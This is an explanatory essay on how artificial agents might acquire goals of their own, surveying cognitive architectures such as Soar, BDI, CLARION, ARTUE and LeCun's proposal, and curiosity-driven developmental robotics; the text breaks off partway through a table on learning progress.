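# How goal-directed behaviour could develop in artificial agents

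## What goals and agency are, and where a goal can come from

For decades, engineers have built machines that pursue goals, such as chess programs that play for checkmate and navigation systems that guide a car to an address. In nearly all of them, a person chose the goal and wrote it in. It is much less clear whether a machine could develop goals that nobody specified one by one, and whether such a machine would count as an agent or only as an elaborate instrument. These questions are hard partly because psychologists, philosophers and programmers use the same few words differently.

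### Goals, rewards and policies

The psychologists Elliot and Fryer proposed in 2008 that a goal is "a cognitive representation of a future object" which an organism is committed to approach or avoid. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) adopt this definition in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning systems that set their own goals ("autotelic" comes from the Greek for self and end). They draw three consequences from it. The system must represent the goal. Because the representation concerns the future, the system's behaviour is proactive and more than a reaction to what is present. The system is also committed to the goal, so the representation influences what it does. A picture of a lit lamp stored in memory is not a goal if it has no effect on behaviour. For machines, they add a test that measures progress, which provides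 a way to tell whether the goal has been achieved.

Taken literally, the word "organism" excludes every machine. Colas and colleagues replace the organism with a learning program. This is reasonable for engineering purposes, but it assumes that something other than an organism can have goals, which some philosophers consider an open question.

A household thermostat shows how much the definition excludes. When the dial is set to 20 degrees, the device turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. It has a policy, the machine-learning term for the rule by which a system chooses its next action from its situation. Policies are usually learned, but the thermostat's is a simple rule that was not. Whether the thermostat also has a goal depends on how strictly we read the definition. The dial specifies a state of the room, and comparing the dial with the thermometer shows whether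 the room is in that state. But nothing in the device represents what the room will be like in ten minutes or how the heating will affect it. On a strict reading, the householder has the goal and the thermostat has a rule that serves it. On a very loose reading of "representation", the dial setting could still count as a minimal kind of goal.

A traditional chess program meets this standard more easily. Before it moves, it generates the positions its possible moves would lead to, works through the replies, and picks the line that scores best. Checkmate is a goal for the program, though one a programmer gave it, because the program can represent checkmate before it occurs and recognise it when it does.

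A chess program might start with random moves and receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. This number is a reward, the quantity that a learning system is trained to increase. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase total reward over time. The total usually discounts later rewards. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the learner maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a constant, at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a win that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much.

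The reward, which textbooks often say defines the agent's goal, is a fair description of the problem the designer has posed, but it reveals little about what is inside the system that solves it. In the standard set-up, as Colas and colleagues point out, the learner receives a number for each step it takes and has no access to the function that produces the numbers. Once a chess program has been trained, for example, the designer can stop sending the numbers and the program will play as before. It may have learned to represent checkmate and look ahead for it, or it may equally have learned to match patterns on the board to good moves without representing any end state, and we cannot tell which from its win rate.

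### Drives, curiosity and habits

Imagine a small robot on wheels with a camera, a battery and a gripper, alone in a room. The room contains a lamp the robot can switch on, a ball, a television showing random noise, and a charging dock. The lamp's switch works every time. The ball goes roughly where the gripper pushes it and then rolls on. The robot can't affect the noise on the screen, and watching it for longer doesn't make the next frame any easier to predict.

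A drive is a built-in pressure that makes some goals more urgent than others. For example, a designer might build a robot so that a low battery makes reaching its dock more urgent than anything else. The drive is not itself a goal, since a falling voltage does not represent any future state. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between drives and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, they usually treat a desire as a mental representation, whereas a drive may be some more basic mechanism. The entry also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that an explanation in terms of drives sometimes works just as well as one in terms of desires. So watching the robot roll towards its dock does not show whether it is anticipating a full battery or following the dock's beacon because the voltage dropped.

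Children also do many things that serve no such need. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people pursue an activity for its own sake, and *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a study of human adults, contrasts this with seeking food or avoiding pain. In a machine, intrinsic motivation is a learning signal computed from the system's own experience, such as novelty or improvement. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes a reward that depends on the states, actions and events a system has experienced and requires no advance knowledge of the tasks it will face. A motivation can be internal without being intrinsic. The robot's battery gauge is inside the robot, but recharging meets a need for energy, as eating does, and so counts as extrinsic.

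A system can be curious in this way without having goals. Colas and colleagues distinguish rewards based on prediction, which a system gets for meeting something new or surprising, from rewards based on competence, which it gets for achieving goals it has set itself. A robot rewarded for surprise might push the ball around all day without representing any place where the ball should end up. To earn a reward for competence, it must first represent a place for the ball and then try to get it there.

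Behaviour that a goal once guided can stop depending on that goal. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains how to test for this with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, so that it no longer wants them. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If it presses less than before, the pressing was goal-directed, because it depended on expecting a pellet and wanting one. If the rat keeps pressing, although it would refuse a pellet, the pressing has become a habit, which the situation triggers without any representation of the outcome.

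Long practice tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, though not reliably. Bouton reports that rats in one of his laboratory's experiments were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded lever presses, while about 360 can be enough to form a habit in a simpler procedure. These rats worked only while a tone sounded, and about half of the tones brought no pellet. When every tone brought a pellet, a habit did form. Bouton suspects that attention explains the difference, because an animal has little reason to monitor an action whose result is certain.

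According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a goal-directed action must be sensitive both to changes in its causal link to the outcome and to changes in the outcome's value. Suppose the robot always presses the lamp switch when the room gets dark. Then someone cuts the lamp's wire, or fits the robot with a camera that can be blinded by bright light, and the robot learns of this while elsewhere in the room. If it still goes to the switch and presses it, it is acting from habit, even if it looks purposeful. This inference is less safe with real subjects. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) found that people who seemed to act from habit often still had some reason to want the supposedly worthless reward.

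Agency is the most contested of these terms, and what it requires remains in dispute. Broadly, it is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved. When a robot pushes a ball, the ball is merely moved, but the robot may be acting. Most philosophers have tied agency to intentional action, which they explain as movement caused in the right way by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "minimal agency" that beings without mental representations might have. If they do, something could be an agent without having goals in Elliot and Fryer's sense.

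### Five ways a goal can arise

With the robot in its room, one can order the origins of a goal by how much the system itself contributes.

1. The robot executes a goal that someone gives it. An engineer enters "lamp on", along with a brightness reading that counts as success, and the robot finds a way.
2. It derives subgoals. The ball is blocking the path to the switch, so the robot adopts the goal of moving the ball. Nobody mentioned the ball, but the subgoal lapses as soon as the path is clear.
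3. It selects from a goal space that its designers supply, a goal space being the set of all goals a system is able to represent. The designers have made every position on the floor a possible target for the ball, and the robot decides which ones to practise.
4. It invents goals outside the supplied space. With nothing but floor positions to start from, the robot comes to aim at casting the ball's shadow on the far wall, for which it needs both a new representation and a new test of success.
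5. It changes what it values. At first the robot prefers whatever will teach it a new skill. Later it comes to care more about leaving the room as it found it, and picks its goals accordingly.

This ordering is a device for comparing systems, not an established scale, and its steps are uneven. The step from executing goals to selecting them can be tiny. When engineers train a system to pursue many goals, they usually define the goals and write a reward function for each. Colas and colleagues observe that moving the goal generator inside such a system is often enough to make it set its own goals. That generator might do little more than pick at random. A robot that picks its next ball position this way technically selects its own goals, though few people would find that impressive.

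Invention raises a different difficulty, because whether a goal lies outside a goal space depends on how broadly the designers defined that space. A space of floor coordinates is narrow, but some systems take goals in ordinary language, which can describe a shadow on a wall as easily as a ball on a floor. If a system can represent anything a sentence can express, almost no goal is new in the sense that invention requires, and the interesting question becomes why the system chose a particular goal.

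A robot can change what it pursues without changing its values. If it prefers learning new skills, it may move on from a ball to a lamp once it has mastered the ball. Its values change only if that preference changes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described something close to this in 1971, when he argued that persons differ from other agents in having second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have and be moved by. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a robot. If its designers wrote the rule by which its preferences change, one could argue that it is still carrying out their values, because they chose how its preferences would change.

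### Two research traditions

Two fields studied these problems long before large language models existed, and they started from nearly opposite ideas of what a mind is.

A cognitive architecture is a fixed organisation of memory, perception, decision and learning within which all of a system's behaviour arises. The idea grew out of the symbolic tradition in artificial intelligence. *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007) traces that tradition back to the cybernetics of 1943 to 1953. The early cyberneticians wanted to replace the metaphysics of mind with a science based on logic. From 1956 onwards, the dominant approach treated thinking as computation over internal symbols that describe the world. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put this approach in its strongest form in 1976, when they proposed that a physical system for manipulating symbols is both necessary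 and sufficient for general intelligence. On their account, such a system solves problems by search, building and altering symbol structures until one of them is a solution.

Symbolic systems are attractive for studying goals because a goal in such a system is an explicit structure that a person can read and edit. This reliance on explicit symbols is also a weakness. Vernon and colleagues note that the symbols are usually the designer's own description of the world, which works well only while the system stays near the conditions the designer wrote it for. Beyond those conditions, someone has to add more knowledge by hand.

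Developmental robotics, which builds robots that acquire skills step by step as children do, began as a reaction against this picture. In 1950, Alan Turing raised the possibility of a machine that learns like a child, but systematic work began only towards the end of the century. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003) traces the field's origin to dissatisfaction with the mind-as-computer metaphor, which reduced the body to an output device for commands worked out elsewhere. Critics also objected that the symbolic tradition left almost no role for development. The standard example was Noam Chomsky's theory of language, in which the genome supplies a universal grammar and learning only adjusts some settings.

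In 1982 the psychologist Masao Toda suggested studying "fungus eaters", imaginary creatures that are very simple but have everything they need to get by in the world. Two years later Valentino Braitenberg argued for a "synthetic psychology" that would try to understand behaviour by building things that behave. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks showed that a machine can often do without a detailed inner model of its surroundings because it can look at them again. Lungarella and colleagues saw adding development to this programme as a small further step. Engineers hoped it would produce more adaptable robots, and psychologists hoped to test theories of infancy on robots, which they could damage without ethical concerns.

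The two traditions also differ on motivation. In the survey by Vernon and colleagues, the typical motivation of a symbolic system is to get past an impasse in a problem it already has. The typical motivation of what they call an emergent system, which organises itself through interaction with its surroundings, is to enlarge the range of interactions open to it. Some researchers in the emergent tradition also hold that a system's representations have meaning only in so far as they help to keep the system going.

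This history and more recent work on machine learning have produced four views of how an artificial system could get goals of its own. On the architectural view, designers should build the machinery that forms, ranks and drops goals. On the developmental view, goals should grow out of exploration, as they seem to in infants. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) start from the observation that children apparently find exploration rewarding in itself, and ask whether a machine could too. Supporters of the training view expect goal pursuit to come from training at large scale, and they point to language-model agents, which are large language models run in a loop with tools, memory and an environment to act on. On the self-maintenance view, none of this is enough, because only a system that maintains its own organisation has anything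 at stake, and so only such a system has goals that are really its own. People who hold these views disagree about how much a designer must build in before a system can acquire goals, whether the system needs a body and some sort of childhood, which conditions make something an agent, and what experiment could show that a goal is present and where it came from.

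## The architectural view: design the machinery that forms and manages goals

On the architectural view, designers should give a machine an explicit store of goals, along with procedures for adding, ranking and dropping them. Suppose the robot in the room sets off towards the lamp, stops halfway and turns to the charging dock. An engineer who wants to know why it turned can read its store of goals. The store might contain "lamp lit", which a person requested at noon, and "battery full", which the robot added when its charge fell below 20% and which has the higher priority. If a trained network controlled the robot instead, the engineer would have to run experiments on the network to find out why it turned.

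The engineer can also change those priorities without retraining. If the robot records why it adopted each goal, it can drop a goal when the reason disappears, for instance when daylight makes the lamp unnecessary. It can also explain an action by tracing it to the goal it served and the belief that made it look useful. In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) expect agents to cope better with changes in their surroundings if they represent the importance of each goal and manage their pending goals.

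In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures and examine 84 of them. They find that symbolic designs, in which goals are easiest to read, excel at planning and reasoning but handle perception and changing environments less well. Most architectures that appeared after 2000 are hybrids that combine symbols with neural networks or similar methods.

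### Soar: a subgoal for every impasse

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar in the early 1980s. A Soar program has a working memory, which represents the current situation and goal in symbols, and a large set of if-then rules. On each cycle, every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires. Some rules propose operators, which are possible next steps, and others add preferences among them. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator.

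Sometimes the preferences aren't enough for the program to proceed. There may be no proposed operator, two proposals with no preference between them, or a selected operator that the program can't carry out directly. Soar treats this as an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. The program works on the subgoal with the same cycle of rules and operators, and may reach further impasses that create subgoals beneath it.

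The ball lies between the robot and the lamp switch. The rules propose pushing the ball aside and driving round it, but no rule ranks one above the other. This tie is an impasse, so Soar creates a subgoal to choose between them. The robot simulates both and finds that pushing works but the gap by the wall is too narrow to drive through. It adds a preference for pushing, which ends the impasse, and Soar deletes the subgoal along with the temporary reasoning done for it.

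Before that reasoning disappears, Soar works out which facts about the original situation the result depended on. It then stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. Soar's developers call this chunking. The next time the robot meets a ball in front of a narrow gap, the new rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

A chunk resembles a habit because it replaces deliberation with a direct response to the situation. But if the reasoning behind it relied on the goal of reaching the switch, the chunk includes that goal among its conditions and stops firing once the robot no longer has it. The behaviour stays goal-directed in that respect, but it is less sensitive to changes in cause and effect. If someone bolts the ball to the floor, the robot will still prefer to push it until a failed push or some other rule makes it reconsider.

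All of these subgoals serve a goal that the program already had. Powell and colleagues say that Soar derives every other goal it might ever pursue by breaking down its top-level goals, which they consider restrictive. If a robot's only top-level goal is a lit lamp, it can discover through an impasse that it needs to move a ball, but not that something else in the room matters more than the lamp.

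### Belief-desire-intention systems: when to stay committed

A program may have several top-level goals that it cannot pursue together. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems handle this by separating desires from intentions. Desires are the states a program would prefer, which may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has committed to, together with plans for achieving them. The program's beliefs are the information it has about the world.

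A typical BDI program runs in a loop. It updates its beliefs from its sensors and lists the options that those beliefs and its existing intentions leave open. It then deliberates, choosing among the options and committing to the ones it chooses. For each intention, it picks a plan, often from a library that programmers wrote, and carries out a step. Before the next step, it may reconsider the intention.

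The idea of giving commitment its own place in this loop comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As Ferreira (2026) summarises his point in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, intentions do more than desires because they constrain later deliberation and keep behaviour organised beyond the present moment. If the robot intends to light the lamp in the next minute, it need not consider every ball position it could practise in the meantime, and it can rule out any option that would take it to the far side of the room. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalised the idea, treating intention as choice with commitment. On their account, an agent keeps a goal it has committed to at least until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. In a common variant, it may also drop the goal when its original reason for having it lapses.

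How often a program should reconsider its plans depends on how quickly its surroundings change. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 in a simulated grid world where opportunities to score appeared and vanished. They compared bold agents, which finished their plans before thinking again, with cautious agents, which reconsidered often. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted less time deliberating, while cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly.

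In *robo-CAMAL*, Davis and Gwatkin (2010) put a BDI design on a physical robot that moved around a walled maze containing a ball and a second robot. Each goal has a condition for success and a number for its importance. The robot starts with no understanding of what its actions do and has to learn which behaviour suits which goal. It does this by scoring associations, each of which links a belief, a goal and a behaviour. One association might link the belief that the ball is to the right with the goal of hitting it and the behaviour of turning right and moving forward. The robot picks the highest-scoring association that fits its current beliefs and goals, and breaks ties by the importance of the goal. Success raises an association's score and failure lowers it.

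In one mode of operation, the importance of goals also changes. A goal becomes less important when no available behaviour achieves it, and temporarily less important after the robot has achieved it, so the robot can move on from a hopeless or completed goal on its own. But a user has to write the goals beforehand, in sets that Davis and Gwatkin call attitudes, such as attacking or defending in a football game. The user also has to switch the robot from one set to another, and can only do so while it is not running. The robot learns how to achieve its goals and, to some extent, which of them to favour.

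Some architects don't count BDI systems as cognitive architectures. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, Laird holds that a cognitive architecture must change through development and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks, and that BDI is a toolkit for building agents. Ferreira identifies a different gap, in timing. Having a lasting intention doesn't determine whether it should lie dormant, become active, wait or lapse, so a system also needs some measure of what is urgent now.

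### CLARION: drives that make goals urgent

CLARION, a hybrid architecture that Ron Sun developed, obtains this measure from drives. In CLARION a drive is a number that the system recalculates as conditions change, and that affects which explicit goal the system adopts. Sun gives the strength of a drive as

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline.

The deficit measures how far the system is from having what it needs, and the stimulus measures how strongly its current surroundings offer it. The gain sets how responsive the drive is, and the baseline is the drive's strength when nothing is provoking it.

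Suppose the robot's battery is at 15%, a deficit of 0.85, and the dock is two metres away in full view, which we score as a stimulus of 0.9. With a gain of 1 and a baseline of 0.05, the energy drive has a strength of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.815. If the battery were at 95%, a deficit of 0.05, the same dock would produce a strength of only 0.095. These inputs are illustrative, since a designer has to choose how to convert volts and metres into numbers between 0 and 1.

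CLARION then scores each candidate goal by adding up the strengths of the drives it would serve, each weighted by the goal's relevance to that drive. Suppose the robot also has an exploration drive with a strength of 0.4, and that docking serves only the energy drive, practising with the ball serves only the exploration drive, and each goal is fully relevant to the drive it serves. Docking scores 0.815 and practising with the ball scores 0.4. The system selects goals with some randomness, so the robot will usually dock but will occasionally play with the ball.

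Multiplying stimulus by deficit makes the robot opportunistic, which can lead it to neglect an urgent need. If the dock is behind a cupboard, so that the stimulus falls to 0.1, the energy drive drops to 0.135 although the battery is just as low. The robot then prefers the ball just when it most needs to start looking for the dock. A designer who foresees this problem can prevent it by raising the baseline or by letting a remembered dock count as a stimulus. Sun has been more interested in whether CLARION behaves as people do than in how well it performs, and people also neglect needs that nothing around them brings to mind.

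### Goal-driven autonomy: new goals from failed expectations

Drives rank goals that a system can already consider, but they don't determine how it should respond to events its plan did not allow for. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presents ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), a program built to handle such events, and proposes goal-driven autonomy as the general design behind it.

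The design begins with an ordinary planner. In Powell and colleagues' formal version, the planner receives a model of the environment, the current state and a goal. It returns a sequence of actions and a sequence of expectations, which are conditions that should hold after each action. A controller sends the actions to be carried out and compares the results with the expectations. When the two differ, the controller tries to explain the difference, forms a goal in response and selects which goal the planner should work on next. The controller treats the planner as a black box, so engineers can replace the planner without rewriting the rest.

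One full cycle in the room might go as follows.

1. Expectation. A person has asked for light, so the robot's goal is "lamp lit". The planner returns two actions, driving to the switch and pressing it. It expects the robot to be at the switch after the first and the brightness reading to be above 50 after the second.
2. Discrepancy. The robot presses the switch and the reading stays at 3. The controller records that it expected a lit lamp and observed a dark one.
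3. Explanation. The bulb may have failed, the robot may have missed the switch, or the power may be off. The robot can also see that the indicator on its dock has gone out. Only a power cut accounts for both observations, so the robot adopts that belief.
4. Goal formulation. A rule in the robot states that if the power is off and the battery is below half, it should form the goal "battery conserved", with an importance of 5. The battery is at 40%, so the rule applies.
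5. Goal management. Two goals are now pending, and "lamp lit" has an importance of only 2. The controller suspends it and passes "battery conserved" to the planner, which returns a plan to stop the motors and wait, along with the expectation that the dock's indicator will stay dark.

When the indicator comes back on, that expectation fails too. The robot attributes the change to the return of power, drops the goal of conserving its battery and resumes work on the lamp. A robot that could only make new plans for its original goal would have kept pressing the switch.

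Goal-driven autonomy depends heavily on which expectations the agent forms. If the robot formed an expectation about every pixel it saw, the random noise on the television in the corner would produce a discrepancy at every moment, and the robot would never do anything but respond to it. It avoids this only because its model of the room contains lamps, switches and power but no television frames. An agent can also miss discrepancies that matter. When engineers tested goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software at one point failed to track the vehicle's motion. The vehicle strayed far from its intended course, but the software did not report this to the goal-reasoning program, which therefore had no discrepancy to respond to.

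### What the ARTUE experiments compared

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE on three scenarios in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers. McKenney and Ruml (2023) describe the scenarios in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*. In Scouting, a ship is identifying nearby vessels when a hidden submarine attacks, and ARTUE should add the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. In Iceberg, a ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm arises, and the ship has to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking vessel. In SubHunt, a ship is hunting a submarine that lays mines, and the ship also has to clear the mines.

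Molineaux and colleagues reported that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary to the result. In a 2013 follow-up, they used a commercial-style strategy game as well as the Navy simulator. According to *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017), the follow-up compared a planner that had a goal reasoner with one that planned once at the start and one that replanned for its initial goal. The planner with the goal reasoner did best.

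These results support the claim that a system should be able to change its goals when circumstances change, but they are weaker evidence that it needs a special component to do so. A program that is only allowed to replan for its original goal of delivering cargo cannot decide to rescue sailors, however good its plans are. McKenney and Ruml compare the removal test to taking the carburettor out of an engine. The engine stops, but fuel injection might have worked better.

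Their alternative is for the designer to assign costs to events instead of giving the program a list of goals. The program's only aim is to keep the total cost low. In their simulation, a Navy ship protects cargo ships from submarines that it can detect only from one square away. Each move costs 1. Damage to the Navy ship costs 10 and losing it costs 40. For a cargo ship, the costs are 20 and 80.

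The ship chooses its moves by hindsight optimisation. The program imagines N complete versions of the world that fit what it has observed, each with the submarines in particular places. For each action a that it could take now, it works out the cheapest way to continue in every imagined world, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. It then takes the action with the lowest average:

Q(a) = (1/N) × Σ [immediate cost of a in world i + lowest cost of continuing from there].

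With 30 imagined worlds and a horizon of five steps, this program performed better on average across 200 randomly generated worlds than ships that patrolled a fixed route or reacted to nearby attacks. Only a version that could see every submarine did better. The ship also began to patrol around the cargo ships, although nobody had given it a rule or goal for patrolling. In an earlier experiment by Paredes and Ruml with the same method, a simulated harvester set off for food seven squares from its base, found other food at the fourth square, and turned back with that instead.

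The evidence is limited because McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE on their problem, and their seven-by-seven grid was far simpler than the Navy simulator. Their patrolling and reacting ships resemble the programs that ARTUE had beaten, so the experiment repeats ARTUE's success in a different setting without showing which design is better. Hindsight optimisation also tends to undervalue actions whose only benefit is information, such as going to look for a submarine, because it treats each imagined world as fully known.

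The two designs differ in what an observer can inspect. When ARTUE hunts a submarine, the goal is an entry in its store. When the cost-minimising ship patrols, "patrol" is an observer's description of its moves, and nothing inside the program represents it. An engineer can read the costs and check the imagined futures, but cannot delete the patrol without changing something else. The program still looks ahead and has an aim, but it loses some of the advantages of explicit goals.

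### LeCun's proposal: a fixed cost and a configurator

The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun proposed an architecture on similar principles in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Like the Navy ship, his agent would choose actions by predicting their consequences and comparing costs. But it would learn to make these predictions from experience, using a neural network he calls a world model, and most of its other parts would be trainable too.

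The cost is the sum of two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, and the designers fix it permanently. It could include terms for physical damage, low energy or being too close to a person, and terms that encourage curiosity. The other part is a trainable critic, a network that learns from the agent's memory to predict how much intrinsic cost a situation will lead to later. For the robot, a battery at 15% might add little intrinsic cost at present, but the critic would have learned that a low charge far from the dock usually leads to a large intrinsic cost later. The critic therefore handles the hidden dock better than the product of stimulus and deficit does, provided the robot has had enough experience to train it.

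To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the states they would produce, and adds up the costs of those states. It then adjusts the actions to lower the total. Because every part is differentiable, meaning that small changes in its input have a calculable effect on its output, the agent can often work out which way to adjust them. It carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result, and plans again.

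Another module, the configurator, prepares the others for the current task. It can change the weights on the different cost terms and set the critic to reward a subgoal, such as reaching the switch before pressing it. The configurator therefore performs many of the functions of goal formulation and goal management in ARTUE. LeCun described what it should do but left open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

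Researchers have made the most progress on the proposal's world model. In 2025, a team at Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, presented V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then plan movements for arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. A person supplied the goal as a picture of the desired result, and the planner searched for actions whose predicted outcome matched it. When the task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. People therefore did the configurator's job, and the distance between the predicted outcome and the picture replaced the intrinsic cost. The experiments are evidence that learned predictions can guide a robot towards a goal it has been given, but they didn't test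 whether the full architecture would produce goals of its own.

### Whether the goals are only the designer's

One objection to all of these systems is that every goal they have comes from something a designer wrote. Soar breaks down a goal it is given. The BDI robot chooses from sets that its users prepared. In the worked example, the robot "formed" the goal of conserving its battery, but an engineer had already written the rule that linked power cuts to that goal. Powell and colleagues concede that ARTUE cannot respond properly to a situation unless someone has encoded the relevant knowledge.

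One response is to let the system learn those rules. Powell and colleagues built a version called T-ARTUE, which starts with no knowledge of which goals to select and asks an expert when it is unsure. If the expert has recommended shelter at the first signs of several storms, T-ARTUE looks for what those situations had in common and proposes a rule, which the expert can confirm or reject. The expert can also criticise its choices after each trial. In tests, a program stood in for the expert. T-ARTUE held 90% of the best attainable performance after five trials in SubHunt and 15 in Iceberg, asking an average of 26.9 and 11.2 questions respectively. Without criticism, an early mistake could persist and sometimes led to complete failure. T-ARTUE needs much less engineering than ARTUE, but it still relies on the expert to judge which goal fits which situation.

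Another response is to write down motives so general that they fit any task. M-ARTUE, another successor to ARTUE, has three: achieving the goals its operators set, preserving resources and future options, and visiting states it has not visited. Each motive has an urgency that depends on the current state. For example, the urgency of serving the operators grows with the time since the system last achieved one of their goals. Each plan has a fitness for each motive, and M-ARTUE selects the goal whose plan has the highest sum of urgency × fitness across the three motives. Engineers define the motives in terms of the planner's own model, so they don't need to write new rules for each environment. On a simulated task with Mars rovers, M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE, even though it lacked ARTUE's hand-written rules for selecting goals.

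Architects can also question the standard behind the objection. People did not choose hunger, curiosity or the wish for company, yet we don't usually conclude that their goals belong to evolution. On this argument, what matters is whether a system uses its own experience to derive particular goals from its basic motives. The reply has some force against anyone who requires goals to have no outside source. The patrolling ship is a modest example, since its designers wrote the costs but could leave the strategy to the program.

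But the comparison with evolution works best for systems whose built-in motives are few and broad. People evolved to feel hunger, but they have to learn what food is and where to get it. A rule that tells the robot to conserve its battery during a power cut is closer to an instruction that takes effect later. Architectures also differ in which goals they can represent. M-ARTUE can only select goals that its planner can describe, so a robot whose planner represents only ball positions and switches will never aim to cast a shadow on the wall, however strong its motive to explore. Other architectures, such as GRAIL and OaK, are meant to discover their goals through learning.

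### Language models inside the architecture

Designers can use a language model to get round the limited vocabulary, because it can describe a goal that nobody put in the planner's list. James Kirk, Robert Wray and colleagues, including Laird, tried this with an agent built on Soar in their 2024 paper *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*. When the agent had to learn a household task such as tidying a kitchen, it prompted a language model for goals for the objects it found. It requested several answers and checked each one against its stored knowledge, for instance whether it could interpret the words and whether the object existed in that kitchen. It then prompted the model to repair the answers that failed, and selected among those that passed.

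The agent completed between 77% and 94% of its tasks without human supervision, and all of them when a person could confirm or reject the proposed goals. The language model made suggestions that no programmer had written, and Soar stored the accepted ones in a form that people could read and correct. A person still chose the overall task of tidying the kitchen, and the agent worked out what that involved.

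In 2025, Wray, Kirk and Laird looked for the recurring designs of older architectures in systems based on language models, and used the missing ones to predict where those systems would be weak. Ferreira argues that most current AI agents lack a way of deciding when to act. They can carry out long tasks, revise their plans and check their progress, but they usually start only in response to something external, such as a request, a schedule or an incoming event. Ferreira calls this the activation problem and gives the example of a personal assistant handling three things almost at once. An important system at its user's workplace has raised an alarm, relatives are texting about an event at a child's school, and the user has gone hours without moving. The alarm should probably come first, but the messages should take priority if they said that a child was on the way to hospital, and the signals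 alone don't determine the order.

In Ferreira's architecture, the system continually compares what it perceives with its lasting commitments and the limits of its authority. It may then act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing. The paper is purely theoretical, so it remains to be shown that such a design would make these judgements well. If a language model does the judging, designers also lose some of the transparency they wanted from an architecture. The engineer who opens the robot's store of goals will still find "cast a shadow on the far wall", with a priority and a time beside it. But the recorded reason will be whatever explanation the language model produced, and the engineer would have to study the model itself to find out whether that was why it proposed the goal.

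## The developmental view: curiosity that follows learning progress

Most of the goals in those architectures come from an engineer's rules, an expert's advice or a language model's suggestions. Supporters of the developmental view would instead give the robot only a general urge to learn, leave it in the room, and let its interests form from what it finds there.

Oudeyer and colleagues argue for this approach partly by pointing to the limits of teaching a robot each task by hand. Roboticists who want to teach a difficult task often build easier versions of it, lead the robot through them in order, and write a reward function for the task. This may be feasible for one or two tasks, but a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually be able to do thousands, and nobody can do all this for that many, or for tasks that nobody has foreseen. The roboticists may also get the order wrong,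 because a version that looks simpler to a person can be harder for the robot's learning program.

Adults help children learn, but infants largely decide for themselves what to attend to, and often prefer a bunch of keys or a magazine to the toy an adult picked out. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White argued that needs such as food and sex could not explain this kind of exploration. Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1960 that the most rewarding situations have an intermediate level of novelty, between the familiar and the completely new. Skills a child acquires in play may prove useful years later, for problems that neither the child nor its parents had in mind.

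However, "novelty" and "challenge" are vague terms, and a robot's reward must be a number. In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) classify the ways researchers have tried to define such a reward. Rewards based on prediction are called knowledge-based intrinsic motivation.

### Why surprise is not enough

The simplest reward for curiosity is prediction error. The robot learns to predict what its sensors will register after each action, and its reward is the size of its mistakes. This seems reasonable because a mistake suggests there is something left to learn. It works well when the world is deterministic, or when randomness affects every part of it equally.

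If a robot seeks out its own prediction errors and its room contains a television showing random noise, it will sit in front of the screen indefinitely, because it can never predict the noise. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. It also arises with things that aren't random but are too complex for the robot's learning program or have causes its sensors can't detect. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall at speed because it can't predict how it will bounce.

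One proposal is to reward learning progress instead, meaning the rate at which the robot's predictions improve. Suppose the robot has recorded its average prediction error for three things in the room.

| | Earlier error | Recent error | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Television | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

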